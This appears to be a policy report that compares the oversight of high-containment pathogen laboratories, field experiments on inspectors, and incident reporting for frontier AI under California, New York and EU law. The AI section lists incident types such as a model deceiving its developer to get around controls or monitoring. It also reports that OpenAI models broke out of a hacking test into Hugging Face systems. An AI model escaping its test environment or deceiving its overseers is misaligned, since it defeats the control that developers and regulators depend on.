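CDC inspectors arrived for a routine visit 13 days later. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), they recorded 47 departures from the rules, but none of the violations that the CDC later uncovered. They couldn't have discovered the infection, because the researcher still felt well. She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and a doctor thought she had flu. When she didn't recover, a specialist found an unidentified microbe in her blood, and she remembered that the experiment had involved *Brucella*. The state's public health laboratory confirmed the infection on 16 April.

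She told the university, which was legally required to tell the CDC but didn't. In November 2006, GAO staff visited the university and asked whether any laboratory worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were at the meeting, and none of them mentioned it.

The Sunshine Project, the activist group collecting universities' accident records, learned of the infection by chance about a year later, while reading documents it had obtained for another purpose. It demanded the incident records, and the university finally notified the CDC.

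This time the CDC's inspectors had a specific incident to follow up, and they found many other violations. The university had no approval to make *Brucella* airborne. People without clearance had had access to select agents, and vials and infected animals were missing. Clinical records showed that several workers had antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, a sign of past infection that the university had not reported. Some of these violations may have happened after the first visit, in February 2006, so the inspectors didn't necessarily miss all of them then.

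The university disputed the antibody results, saying that one of the workers had recently come from a laboratory in China where the bacterium was present and that another had picked it up years earlier. The CDC still believed the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. The university then stopped reporting raised antibody levels and told the CDC that an exposure should count only once symptoms appear. Only about half of people who catch Q fever develop symptoms, so this definition would have left many infections unreported.

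On 20 April 2007, the CDC ordered the laboratory to stop its *Brucella* work and the university to stop making any select agent airborne. It later extended the order to all of the university's work with select agents, the first time it had suspended such work across an entire entity. In 2008 the university paid a $1 million penalty.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, produced killed anthrax spores for other laboratories. A killed spore keeps its outer shell, so scientists can use it to develop detectors and diagnostic tests. Dugway's staff irradiated each lot of spores, tested a sample for growth, and issued what they called a death certificate.

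The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had prepared 86 lots of supposedly inactivated anthrax since 2004. Staff retested the 33 lots still in stock, and 17 contained low concentrations of live spores. GAO counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors. Nobody fell ill, though 31 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

Two safeguards had failed at Dugway, the irradiation and the test for surviving spores. Dugway was irradiating more spores at a time than the dose had been shown to kill in experiments. All four military laboratories that killed anthrax did the same, but only Dugway's stocks tested positive. A laboratory can test only part of each lot, because the test uses up the material. If a lot contains ten live spores, testing 5% of it has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of missing all of them. Damaged spores may also repair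 themselves after irradiation, so a lot could pass the test and later contain live spores. The army's investigators couldn't tell whether a better test would have caught the problem.

Earlier incidents at Dugway had been warnings. In 2007 a research facility tested a shipment from Dugway and found live anthrax. The health department's inspector general concluded that Dugway's own test had also shown growth and that Dugway had ignored it. In 2010 Dugway sent out botulinum toxin with a packing slip that wrongly listed the amount as small enough to be exempt from the rules. The inspector general sent a letter after each incident but did not fine Dugway, because it belongs to the federal government.

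These details come from a July 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016). There, Daniel Sosin of the CDC said that Dugway's tests had repeatedly shown growth and that staff had routinely sent those batches back for more radiation. He thought they should have realised that their method had too little margin for error.

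According to the army report, inspectors came only every two or three years, which would mean roughly four to six visits to Dugway over the period. Laboratories were told of the visits in advance, prepared extensively, and tended to cut back their work with select agents while inspectors were there. Inspectors read the written procedures and looked at the state of the rooms but didn't review how staff produced the killed spores. Sosin told the committee that the Select Agent Program set broad standards and did not review every procedure at every entity.

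The military's own inspections were no better. According to National Geographic (2016), the Defense Department's inspector general found that inspectors of military laboratories often lacked training, repeated some inspections and missed others, and that laboratories largely ignored the results. These findings cover military laboratories in general, so they don't prove that every problem occurred at Dugway.

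On 22 May 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016) describes the company as a commercial laboratory in Maryland. Recipients had therefore caught the problem at least twice, in 2007 and 2015.

The CDC took another three months to suspend Dugway's registration. In August, army investigators sampled surfaces at the site and found contamination outside primary containment. The CDC inspected the laboratory again on 27 and 28 August, suspended its anthrax work on the second day, and suspended all its work with select agents on 31 August.

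The U.S. Army named 12 people it should consider holding accountable, including two former commanders. It found that some staff had manipulated the documents supporting the death certificates, and that a "culture of complacency" had existed since at least 2008. It did not find enough evidence to blame the shipments on any one person or failure.

### The CDC's anthrax samples

In June 2014, a year before the Dugway discovery, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria. On 5 June, a scientist treated anthrax and seven other select agents with chemicals that were supposed to kill them. The scientist had borrowed the treatment from colleagues who used it on *Brucella*, which, unlike anthrax, doesn't form spores. Spores are much harder to kill.

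According to the account the CDC (2014) published, the scientist put some of each treated sample on a plate to see whether anything would grow. The colleagues' method allowed 48 hours for this, but the scientist had misunderstood a telephone conversation and checked after 24. Nothing had grown, so the samples went to level 2 laboratories, where staff handled them without the precautions that live anthrax requires.

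The scientist meant to sterilise the plates with steam in an autoclave and throw them away, but had trouble opening the autoclave door, so the plates went back into the incubator. On 13 June, a second scientist took them out and saw anthrax growing. The CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened.

The laboratory reported the incident immediately and closed on 16 June. The CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, though it later decided that only about half of them could have been exposed. The danger was probably very small. The samples that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, compared with only ten minutes for the plated material. In a later experiment, the 24-hour treatment killed all but about four of 50,000 spores.

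No routine inspection caught the unsafe work, which is unsurprising because it lasted eight days. But the laboratory also lacked a written procedure that covered killing every select agent it handled and confirming that it was dead. An inspector could have discovered this on any earlier visit by asking for the procedure. After the incident, inspectors from the Department of Agriculture investigated for two weeks.

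The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out anthrax DNA that contained live bacteria. The recipient, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, discovered the live bacteria. The CDC laboratory then introduced new checks and required a senior scientist's signature before staff shipped DNA from select agents. In 2014 the staff were preparing proteins and didn't follow those checks.

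While reviewing the anthrax incident, the CDC's leaders learned of another. In March 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. The recipients noticed the contamination in May and told the CDC laboratory. Thomas Frieden, then the CDC's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the other required notifications didn't follow. He heard about the incident only in July. CDC reviewers partly attributed the delay to staff not understanding the reporting rules.

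Frieden promised to apply the lessons to laboratories across the country. At the 2015 hearing, a Defense Department official said that his department had not told its laboratories to check their methods after the CDC's mistake. Sosin conceded that the Select Agent Program should have addressed the problem of reliably killing anthrax before the Dugway shipments came to light.

### Smallpox in a cold room

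In July 2014, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff were clearing out a laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland before a move. They found decades-old vials of smallpox in unlabelled cardboard boxes in a cold storage room, and some of the virus was still alive. GAO had told Congress in its 2007 testimony on Texas A&M that only the CDC's laboratories in Atlanta handled smallpox.

NIH had been responsible for inspecting the room, which the FDA rented. GAO found that NIH's checklist didn't require inspectors to look inside containers, so they could have followed it perfectly on every visit and never found the smallpox. They noted cardboard only if someone might trip over it or if it was wet enough to grow mould. NIH said it wasn't responsible for the contents of boxes in rooms that the FDA rented. The FDA said its scientists were responsible for their own materials, but no one had claimed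 these boxes because no one was using them for research.

The White House then urged federal agencies to search all their laboratories. The agencies covered more than 4,000 facilities and checked the inventory and records for over 40 million samples. The U.S. government's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States* (2014) lists 27 discoveries of select agents that nobody had properly registered. Many had belonged to scientists who had since left, and some had pathogen names no longer in use. The agencies found no sign that anyone had come into contact with them.

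Eight of the 27 discoveries were at the CDC, which found 100 vials, and five were at the Department of Agriculture's inspection service. These two agencies run the Select Agent Program, and they accounted for almost half of the discoveries. They may have held more samples than other agencies or searched more carefully. But the program's inspectors start from a list of registered rooms and agents, and forgotten material isn't on that list, so finding it requires searching places where nobody expects it to be.

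### Fort Detrick, where inspectors stopped the work

The army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons is at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In May 2018, a storm flooded the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's waste water. Research stopped for months while the laboratory set up a chemical system to replace it. The new system also required staff to change some of their procedures.

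CDC inspectors visited in June 2019. A spokeswoman for the laboratory told the New York Times that the inspectors had found that staff were not following the new procedures consistently and that the new system had mechanical faults and leaks. She said the leaks had stayed inside the laboratory. In July the CDC suspended the laboratory's work with select agents, which included research on Ebola and plague. It allowed some work to resume in November and restored the full registration in March 2020. There were no reports of illness.

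The problems with the new system could have lasted about a year at most, compared with 11 years at Dugway, and they were easier for an inspector to find. An inspector can see a leak and check whether staff follow a newly written procedure. At Dugway, live and dead spores looked the same, and inspectors would have had to question the science behind a method that the laboratory had used for years.

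The Fort Detrick case shows that inspectors can notice more than paperwork. They found fault with how people worked, and they acted before anyone was known to have been harmed. The case could easily have stayed obscure. If the inspectors had come a few months earlier and persuaded the laboratory to fix a smaller problem, there would have been no suspension and probably no newspaper story.

### Chicago, Pirbright, Reedley and Montana

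In September 2009, a University of Chicago researcher died of plague. He had been working with a weakened strain that the Select Agent Program exempted from its rules because it was considered harmless to healthy people. The strain was weak because it had trouble obtaining iron, but the researcher had an undiagnosed genetic condition that causes iron to build up in the body. CDC investigators suspected that this had allowed the bacteria to thrive, but they never established how he was infected. Doctors learned the cause of death from bacteria in his blood. The program's inspectors had no reason to examine his work because the strain was exempt.

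In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where several laboratories worked with the live virus. Investigators found cracked and leaking drains there. They suspected that contaminated waste water had seeped into the soil and vehicles had then carried mud to the farms, though GAO notes that they hadn't confirmed the cause. Nobody had regularly tested the drains, and there was disagreement over who had to maintain a key pipe. The damage had built up over a long time, but investigators found it only after animals fell ill.

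In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with mice, medical test kits and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. The company had never registered with the Select Agent Program, so the program had never inspected it. CDC staff visited in 2023 and reported finding no select agents. A House committee later criticised the CDC for refusing to test the samples, which left it unclear whether the labels were accurate.

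In 2026 the health department's inspector general opened a review of how NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana vet their staff. The review may uncover a weakness before it causes harm, or there may be no weakness, so opening it does not establish wrongdoing.

### Who found the failures

Leaving out the Montana review, there are eight cases:

| Failure | How long it lasted | Inspections in the meantime | Who brought it to light |
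| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas A&M | About a year unreported | CDC visit 13 days after the infection | Outsider (activist group) |
| Dugway | 2004 to 2015 | Every two to three years | Recipient |
| CDC anthrax | 8 days | None known | Insider, by chance |
| NIH smallpox | Decades | NIH checks that left boxes closed | Insider, by chance |
| Fort Detrick | About a year at most | Found on the June 2019 visit | Inspector |
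| Chicago plague death | Unknown | None by the program for this strain | Sick worker |
| Pirbright | Unknown, but long-term | No regular tests of the drains | Outsider (farms with sick animals) |
| Reedley | Unknown | None by the program | Outsider (city officer) |

Outsiders found three of the eight failures, insiders found two, and an inspector, a recipient and a sick worker found one each. Some of these labels are debatable. The Texas A&M researcher and her doctors discovered her infection long before the activists did, but only the activists reported it to the regulator. Counting the CDC's bird flu mix-up separately would give recipients a second case.

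Inspectors found one in eight of these cases, but they may find a larger share of all serious failures. These cases are well known because they went badly wrong or lasted a long time, and a fault that an inspector catches early rarely does either. Suppose 100 laboratories each develop a serious fault. Inspectors catch 90 of the faults early, and one of those makes the news. They miss the other ten, and seven of those make the news. Inspectors would then have found 90% of the faults but only one in eight of those that made the news.

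The American program's secrecy makes this bias worse. The Center for Public Integrity (2017) reported that the program had ordered five entities to correct problems such as poor decontamination of waste and inaccurate records, but had not publicly named them. Britain, by contrast, publishes its enforcement actions and prosecutions online. Some of the 164 serious departures the American program recorded from 2019 to 2023 might have become as notorious as Dugway if inspectors had missed them, but outsiders can't tell which.

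The table is also biased in the inspectors' favour because it leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, all of which inspectors missed. If the autoclave door had opened, the CDC's anthrax mistake would be one of them. Famous cases therefore can't show whether inspectors usually catch serious faults or miss them.

Hindsight also affects the investigations. Once investigators know that Dugway shipped live anthrax, every batch that needed a second dose of radiation looks like an obvious warning. To learn how often such warnings lead to a serious failure, they would also have to look at laboratories that had similar warnings but no serious failure.

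The Select Agent Program could produce a fairer tally from its own files by taking every release and every serious departure in a single year and recording who noticed it first and how long it had gone on. The tally would still leave out failures nobody noticed, but it wouldn't depend on which ones became famous.

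## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors in other industries

The best way to learn whether inspections make laboratories safer would be a randomised trial of different inspection methods, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest study is a survey experiment by Qin, Tseng and colleagues (2023), *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory*. They showed 188 clinical laboratory workers in Chengdu, China, pairs of imaginary inspection schemes and asked which would make them more willing to follow the safety rules. The workers favoured monthly visits at random times by a member of the safety committee, with emailed feedback and retraining for anyone who did badly. From these choices, the researchers predicted that compliance would rise from 26% under the most basic scheme to 75% under the best one, but they did not observe whether workers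 actually followed the rules.

Evidence on what inspections actually cause therefore has to come from other industries.

### Whether inspections reduce injuries

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspection sites at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, though a study of this size could miss a small one.

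The same researchers then studied a much larger lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work over the inspection year and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the reduction per inspected workplace was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent.

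The evidence for this effect is suggestive but not conclusive. If inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The longer follow-up explains part of the gap, and another part probably comes from an adjustment for workplaces that lost the lottery but that OSHA later inspected anyway. The 3% to 4% figure is safer to rely on because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

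Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This supports scheduling inspections by risk, as the Select Agent Program now does, but OSHA could predict risk from years of injury counts, while most laboratories have few accidents to count.

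Like laboratories' accident reports, these injury counts also depend on the reporting rate, which an inspection may itself change.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits a year and sends the results to the state regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification. But while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

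Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant had no control over the payment.
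- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% did. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, almost three-quarters, fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

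Across all pollutants, re-checks under the old rules found 44% of readings over the limit, while auditors reported 16%. Assuming auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, they disclosed only about a third of the violations. Under the new rules, re-checks found 38% of readings over the limit and auditors reported 33%, or roughly six in seven violations on the same assumption. Duflo and colleagues describe this change as an 80% drop in false reports of compliance. The re-checks let them measure directly how much auditors failed to report, whereas Feinstein had to infer from a statistical model how much nuclear inspectors missed.

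About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator mostly reserved closure notices and power cuts for plants far above the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

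The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The 473 plants were too few to test each change separately, and the researchers also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could attract business by being lenient, which would work against the re-checks. An auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the cost of taking samples.

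The evidence about the individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the start of that year. The new rules did not simply attract more honest firms, because some firms audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more violations at the reformed plants.

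Around three in ten plants filed no audit each year, and the reform did not significantly change that. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

Audits of factories that supply international companies show a similar pattern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 code-of-conduct audits of almost 6,000 suppliers. In a 2021 summary, they report that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors may go easy on whoever pays them. But the researchers did not assign payment at random, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may also be better run.

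### Surprise visits

Two randomised trials have tested surprise inspections, with different results. In Denmark, a national institute accredits hospitals after sending surveyors to check their work. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), 23 public hospitals received a date for a meeting with the surveyors, so they all expected an inspection in the two days before it. The surveyors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12, which were chosen at random.

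The surveyors made more than 16,000 ratings against 113 requirements. Hospitals fell short in 3.5% of ratings when they knew the date of the visit and 4.0% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The results rule out the five-percentage-point difference the researchers had expected, but not a smaller one. The true failure rate on surprise visits could be as high as about 6%, which would mean surveyors found 70% more faults than on announced visits.

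The hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. A laboratory that could lose its registration has much more reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier Australian pilot in which short-notice visits suggested that more organisations would fail to meet the accreditation standard.

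The second trial had real penalties. Chile bans the sale of hake, a fish, every September when it breeds. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency in 2015 to randomise inspections across 106 groups of market vendors. Inspectors visited some groups on a regular schedule, some on days that were hard to predict, and some not at all. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To find out what vendors did when no inspector was around, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

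Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by six points, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. These figures are averages over markets with and without a public information campaign that the researchers tested at the same time.

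Vendors also learned to evade inspectors. Some hid hake in coolers at the back of the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had caught it before the ban, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. Inspections cut open sales of fresh hake by 18 percentage points, but the estimated fall in all hake sales was only 13 points and was not statistically significant. An agency that measured only open sales would have overestimated its success.

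Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspections backfired by giving vendors more chances to learn the loopholes. Sales fell by 16 points with infrequent visits and seven with frequent ones. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

The Danish trial tested whether surprise helps inspectors find more faults, and the Chilean trial tested whether it makes people break the rules less often. Unannounced visits, which made up 62% of the Select Agent Program's inspections in early 2024, could have either effect. The Chilean result is more relevant to a regulator with real penalties, but a laboratory can't repair its ventilation as quickly as a fish stall can change what it sells.

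### Tired inspectors and familiar auditors

The number of violations an inspector records also depends on the inspector's schedule. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors recorded about 3% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. If that effect compounds, a business inspected fourth would have about 9% fewer violations recorded than if it had been inspected first. Inspectors also recorded 5% fewer violations when a visit risked keeping them at work past their usual finishing time.

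Inspectors also recorded about 1.5% more violations at a business for each violation they had recorded at the previous, unrelated one. The researchers suggest that a dirty kitchen leads inspectors to expect poor conditions at the next. The later journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also includes the finding about previous visits.

These schedules weren't randomly assigned, though the researchers checked that inspectors weren't leaving the cleanest businesses until last. The effects are also small compared with the two-thirds of violations that went unreported in Gujarat. Laboratory inspectors often spend days at one site, so the order of visits within a day matters less for them. Fatigue might still matter, since the Department of Agriculture's inspectors told GAO that they spent at least half their time travelling.

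In the factory study, audit teams recorded fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, when they had less experience or training, and when all their members were men. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier summary of the research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, specifies that the relevant training was in auditing. Auditors with higher academic qualifications did not find significantly more violations.

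The researchers see the result for returning teams as support for rotating auditors. But a factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the ones found on the first. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale, so rotation alone is unlikely to prevent this.

### Which findings might apply to laboratories

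| Design feature | Type of evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting workplaces at all | Random selection, two studies | 9% fewer injuries in California; 3–4% fewer in the main federal analysis, short of significance |
| Random assignment, central pay, re-checks and accuracy bonus together | Randomised trial | 80% fewer false reports of compliance; lower emissions |
| Accuracy bonus alone | Before-and-after comparison | More violations reported |
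| Unpredictable visits | Randomised trial | Fewer illegal sales |
| No advance notice, without penalties | Randomised trial | No detectable difference |
| Fewer inspections per day | Correlation | More violations recorded |
| Buyer pays, trained auditors, new team | Correlation | More violations recorded |

The experiments worked because the outcomes were common or easy to measure. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, and a shopper can ask for a fish. Serious laboratory accidents are too rare for this kind of trial. Suppose the registered entities in the United States together had one serious accident a year, and the Select Agent Program gave half of them a better kind of inspection that halved their risk. The trial would need to run for about a century to have a good chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards.

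Reported releases are more common, at 83 from registered entities in 2024. Even so, detecting a 20% reduction would take more than eight years, and longer if some entities have many more releases than others. Better inspections might also change the reporting rate.

A trial could count ordinary violations instead, but a fall in those might not mean fewer disasters. The inspections that reduced everyday workplace injuries may have worked by getting unguarded machines and slippery floors fixed. Dugway's anthrax shipments resulted from a flawed scientific method, which a checklist of everyday hazards would not have covered.

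The Select Agent Program's inspectors work for the government, so laboratories can't shop around for a lenient one. Paying auditors from a central pool would solve a problem these inspections mostly don't have. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants often, and in the year before the trial about one plant in ten had its power or water cut off. More accurate reports might change laboratories' behaviour less under the Select Agent Program, which rarely suspends anyone, although laboratories must correct every departure inspectors record.

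The re-checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. The program could send a second team to a random fifth of laboratories within a few days of an inspection, without showing it the first team's findings. Comparing the two reports would give a rough detection rate for lasting faults such as failed filters, inaccurate inventories and missing training records. The comparison would work less well for brief lapses, such as a scientist handling a vial carelessly, because the second team would arrive too late to see them.

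## How frontier AI developers are audited today

No one routinely inspects frontier AI developers the way the Select Agent Program inspects laboratories. Developers mostly report on themselves, which California already requires and New York will require from 1 January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its own rules in August 2026. The US government examines some models before release, under an arrangement it won't describe publicly, and a few outside organisations run tests with the developers' consent.

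### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Those large companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally.

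SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

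A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

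These definitions are narrow. The first wouldn't cover the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt, whereas a laboratory must report a broken vial even if it infects nobody.

The definitions may leave out an incident described in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the fourth definition could cover the event. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if the models had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

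The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves another gap because it measures computing power, and a company with an efficient training method could build a model that falls below it but is as capable as one above it. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require reports of incidents involving such models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

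A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal where members of the public can also file reports.

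The office must review what developers send, but SB 53 gives it no power to visit a company, question staff or examine a model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young audit industry time to grow. The enacted law dropped this requirement. Another California State Assembly analysis describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

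Under California's SB 53, developers risk a penalty for breaking their own published rules or making materially false statements about them. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law classes as large. The Attorney General would also need to learn of the violation, and the law provides no inspectors to find one.

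New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet binding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, uses the same four definitions of an incident as California's law but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning facts that give it a reasonable belief that it did. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

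New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and together cover the office's running costs. The office has no express power to inspect a company, but it can write new rules. New York could therefore require more information from developers, including what they learned after an incident, without passing another law.

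### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American laws. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories and describes Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed by May 2026.

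The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's rules on severe risks, gives signatories a deadline that depends on what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the copying of weights by an intruder or by the model itself
- ten days for a death
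- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights

In Europe, the reporting period starts when a company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. The company must report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt.

The code also calls for much more detail than California does. The company sends its first report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, and to national authorities where applicable. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report has to explain the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It should also mention related near misses the company noticed, though a near miss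 alone doesn't trigger a report.

Signatories must also notify the AI Office of their safety framework. They need to publish only a summary, and only where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks.

Lawyers disagree about whether this applies to a model that causes trouble during testing. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that similar incidents in future might not be. Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required OpenAI to report at all, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The code's signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release, which supports a broad duty. But the code is voluntary, and the Act prevails where the code's terms conflict with the Act's definitions.

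Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU can compel a developer to give access to a model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the evaluation power, it may appoint independent experts and ask for source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed procedure also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission's own list of its powers does not include unannounced visits to a company's offices.

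So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It regards informal "compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for when those aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

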